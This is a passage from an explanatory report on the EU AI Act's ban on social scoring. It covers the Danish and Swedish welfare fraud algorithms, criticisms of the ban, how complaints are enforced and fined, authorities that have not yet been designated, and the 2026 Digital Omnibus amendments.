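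A claim under Article 5 would also be difficult. The new model analyses two years of data and singles people out for inspection, so it probably meets the conditions on time and unfavourable treatment. But much of the data is already about benefits, so it would be hard to argue that it comes from an unrelated context. The plaintiffs would probably have to show instead that the extra checks are unjustified. The model also appears to be a logistic regression, judging by its published coefficients and odds ratios, and may not count as AI.

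Amnesty International UK's *Denmark* describes the system used by Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish benefits agency, as social scoring that the AI Act prohibits. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) criticised the agency for treating unusual living arrangements and foreign ties as signs of possible fraud, which it said put migrants, disabled people and people on low incomes at risk of discrimination. Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reported that Amnesty examined four of the agency's 60 algorithms, with parts of the data blacked out.

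The agency denies this and says its practices have a legal basis (Hoosen, 2024, *Denmark's AI-Driven Welfare System raises concerns over privacy and discrimination*). Danish authorities also disputed specific findings, according to an editor's note to GIJN's *How We Did It*. Amnesty's claim is a legal argument, not a finding by a court or regulator. It is stronger for some kinds of data than for others. Whether someone lives alone is clearly relevant to a benefit for single parents, even if the checks are intrusive. Using foreign ties is harder to justify, unless the benefit depends on living in Denmark and the ties help show where the person actually lives.

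The Swedish dispute concerns the social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, which used machine learning to select parents for investigation when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. In November 2024 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree. Amnesty called on the agency to stop using it. The agency had refused to give the reporters details of how the model worked, so outsiders could not tell which data led to these results. The results may support a discrimination claim, but the unrelated-context condition of the scoring ban requires evidence about the data.

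### Is the ban too narrow, too vague or unnecessary?

Critics of the ban worry that a state can legalise its own scoring. A parliament could authorise a fraud system by statute, and the government could then call it a lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. The Commission answers that national law must itself comply with EU law. The SCHUFA judgment supports this, since the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national laws authorising automated decisions cannot set aside the GDPR's basic principles. A Dutch court also ruled against SyRI even though the system had its own legislation.

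This answer is legally correct but less reassuring in practice. A bad scoring law stays in force until someone successfully challenges it, and people on benefits rarely have the money or information to bring a challenge. Even after a successful challenge, as the Polish ruling shows, a government can respond to an objection about the form of its rules by putting the same rules in a statute.

One of the Commission's least convincing examples, which concerns refugees, makes the criticism more persuasive. The Commission says the ban does not cover AI systems that use data from refugee camps, such as whether people obeyed the rules, for decisions about resettlement or employment. It reasons that the data is relevant and that procedures under EU migration law should ensure fair treatment. But its own warnings about camp surveillance and priority for resettlement support the opposite conclusion,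 and it does not explain why conduct in a camp, where people have little freedom or privacy, is relevant to whether they should get a job. Refugees are also badly placed to challenge a score.

Businesses complain that words such as "unrelated" and "disproportionate" are too vague to plan by. The Commission replies that each case needs its own assessment and that sectoral rules supply the detail. Some vagueness is unavoidable, since a fixed list of forbidden data would soon be out of date and easy to evade. But the Commission's reply is most convincing for banks, which already have detailed rules on creditworthiness. Shopping platforms have much less guidance, as do welfare agencies in countries whose laws do not specify which data they may use to look for fraud.

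Others doubt that the ban was needed, because existing law already forbids most of what it covers. The GDPR restricts the reuse of data, equality law prohibits discrimination, and consumer law prohibits unfair commercial practices that distort people's choices. Courts and regulators acted against scoring in the Netherlands and Poland without relying on the AI Act.

The ban still adds to existing EU law in several ways. Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions with a person's explicit consent, but consent cannot make a banned social score lawful. The ban can also apply when an official makes the final decision, if the score is important enough to that decision. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, though the SCHUFA judgment has narrowed this difference. EU equality law protects grounds such as sex and ethnic origin but not poverty in general, so the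 ban could help a family that an agency singled out only for being poor. The ban also applies to companies that sell scoring software but never handle personal data themselves, which the GDPR largely doesn't cover.

The older law may nevertheless be the place for a person with a bad score to start. FPF points to the Court of Justice's ruling in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, under which people can demand meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind an automated decision. Without it, a rejected applicant often could not know that her score used data from an unrelated part of her life.

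## Who enforces the ban and what has happened so far

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check AI systems for compliance and can impose penalties. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to one, even if they were not scored themselves. A campaign group could therefore complain on behalf of benefit claimants who are afraid to challenge the agency that pays them.

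### From complaint to decision

Suppose a mother believes that a benefits agency used a vendor's software to choose her for a fraud check because of her husband's nationality. Where she complains depends on her country. Cyprus has a single authority, the Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divides the work among 15 existing bodies, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how states carry out the Act. A country with several authorities must make one of them the single point of contact for the public.

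The authority must take a complaint into account, but the AI Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision on it or to compensation. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell complainants the outcome, and they can go to court if it ignores them.

If the market surveillance authority investigates, it can demand the vendor's documentation, data sets and source code. The vendor and the agency hold nearly all the evidence, so it matters who has to prove what. The European Commission expects providers and deployers, each within their own responsibilities, to be able to show that their scoring is legitimate (paragraph 171 of its guidelines). In this case, the vendor would have to explain how the system works and what data it uses. The agency would have to show that the data is relevant to the benefit and that the extra checks are justified and proportionate.

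This helps the mother, who could hardly prove how the software works. But guidelines cannot change the legal burden of proof, so an agency appealing a fine could still argue that the authority must prove every condition of the ban.

An authority that finds a breach can order the vendor to correct the system or take it off the market within at most 15 working days. If the vendor does not comply, the authority can restrict the system in its own country and must inform the Commission and the other member states. Under the amended Act reproduced by Osborne Clarke, they normally have three months to object, but only 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the other states must also act against the system, so a single complaint could end a product's sales across the EU.

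### When the AI Office handles the case

The Commission's AI Office is the only supervisor for two groups of AI systems, defined in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind chatbots, where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

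A designated marketplace that used its own AI to score customers on their returns would therefore answer to the AI Office, while a smaller shop that did the same would answer to a national authority. National authorities also supervise some systems that would otherwise fall under the AI Office, including certain ones provided by banks, police forces and border agencies.

Some cases will have two supervisors. If an AI company sold a benefits agency a scoring tool built on the company's own model, the AI Office would supervise the company and the national authority would supervise the agency. The Omnibus requires them to cooperate, but each could conclude that the other's part of the case matters more. A national authority that suspects a breach in the AI Office's area can ask the Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

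The AI Office's complaint pages date from the summer of 2026. The trade news site PPC Land describes three routes:

- Any person or organisation can use the general complaints tool for systems that the AI Office supervises. Complainants must identify themselves and say in which country the incident happened.
- People with a professional connection to a company under the AI Office's supervision can report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool.
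- Companies that build on another firm's general-purpose model can complain about that firm. This route covers only the rules for models, so it is no use against a social score.

The mother in the example should use one of these only if her complaint is about a vendor that the AI Office supervises. If she chose the wrong route, the AI Office could, with her consent, pass her complaint to the national authority.

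### How large a fine can be

Breaking one of the Article 5 bans carries the Act's highest fines. For a company, the limit is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two.

If a retail group with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion used AI to score its customers in breach of the ban, the authority could fine it up to €140 million, which is 7% of its turnover, because that is more than €35 million. The Act has no formula for setting the amount below that limit. The authority has to consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted deliberately. It must also consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct, which matters because a banned score will often breach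 the GDPR as well.

| Who breaks the ban | Worldwide turnover | 7% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small software company | €20 million | €1.4 million | €1.4 million |
| Small mid-cap company | €100 million | €7 million | €35 million |
| Large retail group | €2 billion | €140 million | €140 million |
| EU institution | not relevant | not relevant | €1.5 million |
| National public body | not relevant | not relevant | Depends on national law |

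The second row could surprise growing companies. A small mid-cap is a firm that has outgrown the small and medium-sized category. The Omnibus gave these firms the lower limit for most fines under the Act, but not for breaches of the bans. A scoring company's maximum fine can therefore rise about tenfold when it outgrows the smaller category, even if its turnover has barely changed.

The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on companies that obstruct an investigation or ignore its decisions. If the retail group came under the AI Office, the maximum would be about €274,000 a day.

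EU institutions have a separate regime. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine them up to €1.5 million for a banned practice.

Each member state decides whether, and to what extent, authorities can fine its public bodies. This is odd because the Commission first proposed the ban only for public authorities. In a state that chose not to allow such fines, a company could face a €35 million fine for a scoring system that a ministry could run without risking one. The GDPR leaves states the same choice. The Netherlands allows such fines, and in 2022 its data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million over its fraud register.

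A reasonable argument against fining public bodies is that fines only move money from one public budget to another and may leave less for services. An order to stop using a system probably matters more to a claimant than a fine, and authorities can issue one whether or not they can fine the agency. But a fine also penalises what an agency has already done. If an agency risks only an order, it can keep a doubtful system running until somebody objects.

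### Missing authorities

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules on penalties started only on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, the Act's bans already had direct effect in the months between, so people could rely on them in national courts and ask for an injunction. FPF says the supervisory rules also started in August 2025, but the chapter containing the right to complain and most of the investigative powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. For its first 18 months, the ban therefore depended heavily on national law and on people willing to sue.

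Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the ban, and many missed the deadline. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, reported that the Commission's list of single points of contact had entries for eight of the 27 states in March 2026. Three of those eight were still awaiting final adoption at the national level.

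The Future of Life Institute counted again on 17 June 2026. Nine states had designated both required authorities, 12 had made partial progress and six had named neither. One of these authorities oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems and has no role in enforcing the ban, so the count slightly understates how ready states are to enforce it. Spain, for example, already had a market surveillance authority but counted as partial because it had not settled the other one. Germany also counted as partial because its parliament had not yet passed the necessary law, but by July the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact* described the German contact point as if it were in place.

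The gaps matter most in the countries with ongoing disputes about welfare scoring. By June, Denmark had named its authorities, but France and Sweden had only proposals. The Netherlands published a draft law in April that would divide supervision among ten bodies. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a state, but that is slow and does not help a person whose benefits have stopped.

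### The Dutch consultation and the enforcement record

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), started work on the ban before it applied. On 18 December 2024 it asked the public for comments on social scoring systems, as DataGuidance's *Netherlands* recorded. It set out the ban's criteria and asked questions about them.

The human rights groups Amnesty International Nederland, Bits of Freedom and NJCM argued in *Reactie Amnesty International Nederland, Bits of Freedom op de “Oproep tot input”* (2025) for a broad reading of the ban that would cover automated risk profiling. Their response is dated 2 February, two days before the Commission published guidelines that left room for much of this profiling. CAIDP, a research and advocacy group on AI policy, asked for concrete criteria, independent review and clear rules on reusing data. It also found the distinction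 between known, inferred and predicted characteristics ambiguous.

The AP published a summary of the responses in 2025. They came from public institutions, foundations, companies, industry groups and researchers, according to PPC Land. Respondents cited research in which transparency increased people's trust in a scoring procedure but did not reliably prevent unfair results, because people relied too much on the scores. They also warned that people with low scores could find it hard to recover. The summary stresses independent audits and a way to challenge the outcome as remedies.

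The finding about over-reliance weakens an agency's argument that its officials, rather than the score, decide each case. PPC Land reports no conclusion from the consultation about whether any particular existing system is illegal.

The AP has since urged the new Dutch government to speed up implementation of the AI Act, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government*. In *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (July 2026), Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom urged the AP's new chair to put more effort into enforcement, citing the government's regular use of experimental profiling algorithms. In October the AP warned of possible risks from debt collectors' growing use of AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). This warning was not an enforcement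 action, though debt collection is an obvious place to look for banned scores.

In early 2026, FPF knew of no announced enforcement or regulatory action on the scoring ban anywhere in the EU. Claims about a "first case" are suspect unless they identify the authority and the decision. A real case should be documented, because the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches with the names of the parties, and national authorities must report to the Commission every year on banned practices and what they did about them.

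The lack of cases by then is poor evidence that nobody was breaking the ban, because most states had no complete enforcement system and people seldom know they have a score. The ban may also have persuaded companies and agencies to drop risky projects before launch, but nobody can tell from the public record how often this happened.

### The 2026 amendments and the yearly review

The Digital Omnibus added two bans to Article 5, neither of which concerns scoring. One covers AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other systems that create child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

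The European Parliament and Council used the Omnibus to delay the Act's high-risk duties, which cover credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, a scoring system that falls just outside the ban does not have to meet the high-risk duties, though the GDPR and equality law still apply.

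A high-risk system already on the market or in service before December 2027 comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A welfare agency could therefore start using a fraud model today and have more than three and a half years before the high-risk duties applied, if it did not redesign the model. A private lender with an unchanged system has no final deadline. These delays do not apply to banned scores, because the Omnibus expressly keeps Article 5 in force for older systems.

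The delay may also make the ban harder to enforce. Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation, which an authority would want when investigating where a score's data came from. Some broad access powers, including access to source code, refer specifically to high-risk systems, so a vendor might dispute their use until the classification rules apply.

Some organisations will prepare early. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the AP told organisations that must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it to start preparing now. The Omnibus also helps agencies that want to check their own tools by letting them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It mentions risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example, but does not oblige the agencies using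 them to look for bias.

The Commission must consider every year whether the list of bans needs to change. It can amend the list of high-risk uses itself, within limits, but only Parliament and the Council can change Article 5. They adopted the Omnibus about eight months after the Commission proposed it, so they can make such changes fairly quickly. A future amendment could settle how the proportionality test applies to a score based only on personal characteristics. National authorities' yearly reports should provide evidence for such a change, but states without a working authority will have little to report.
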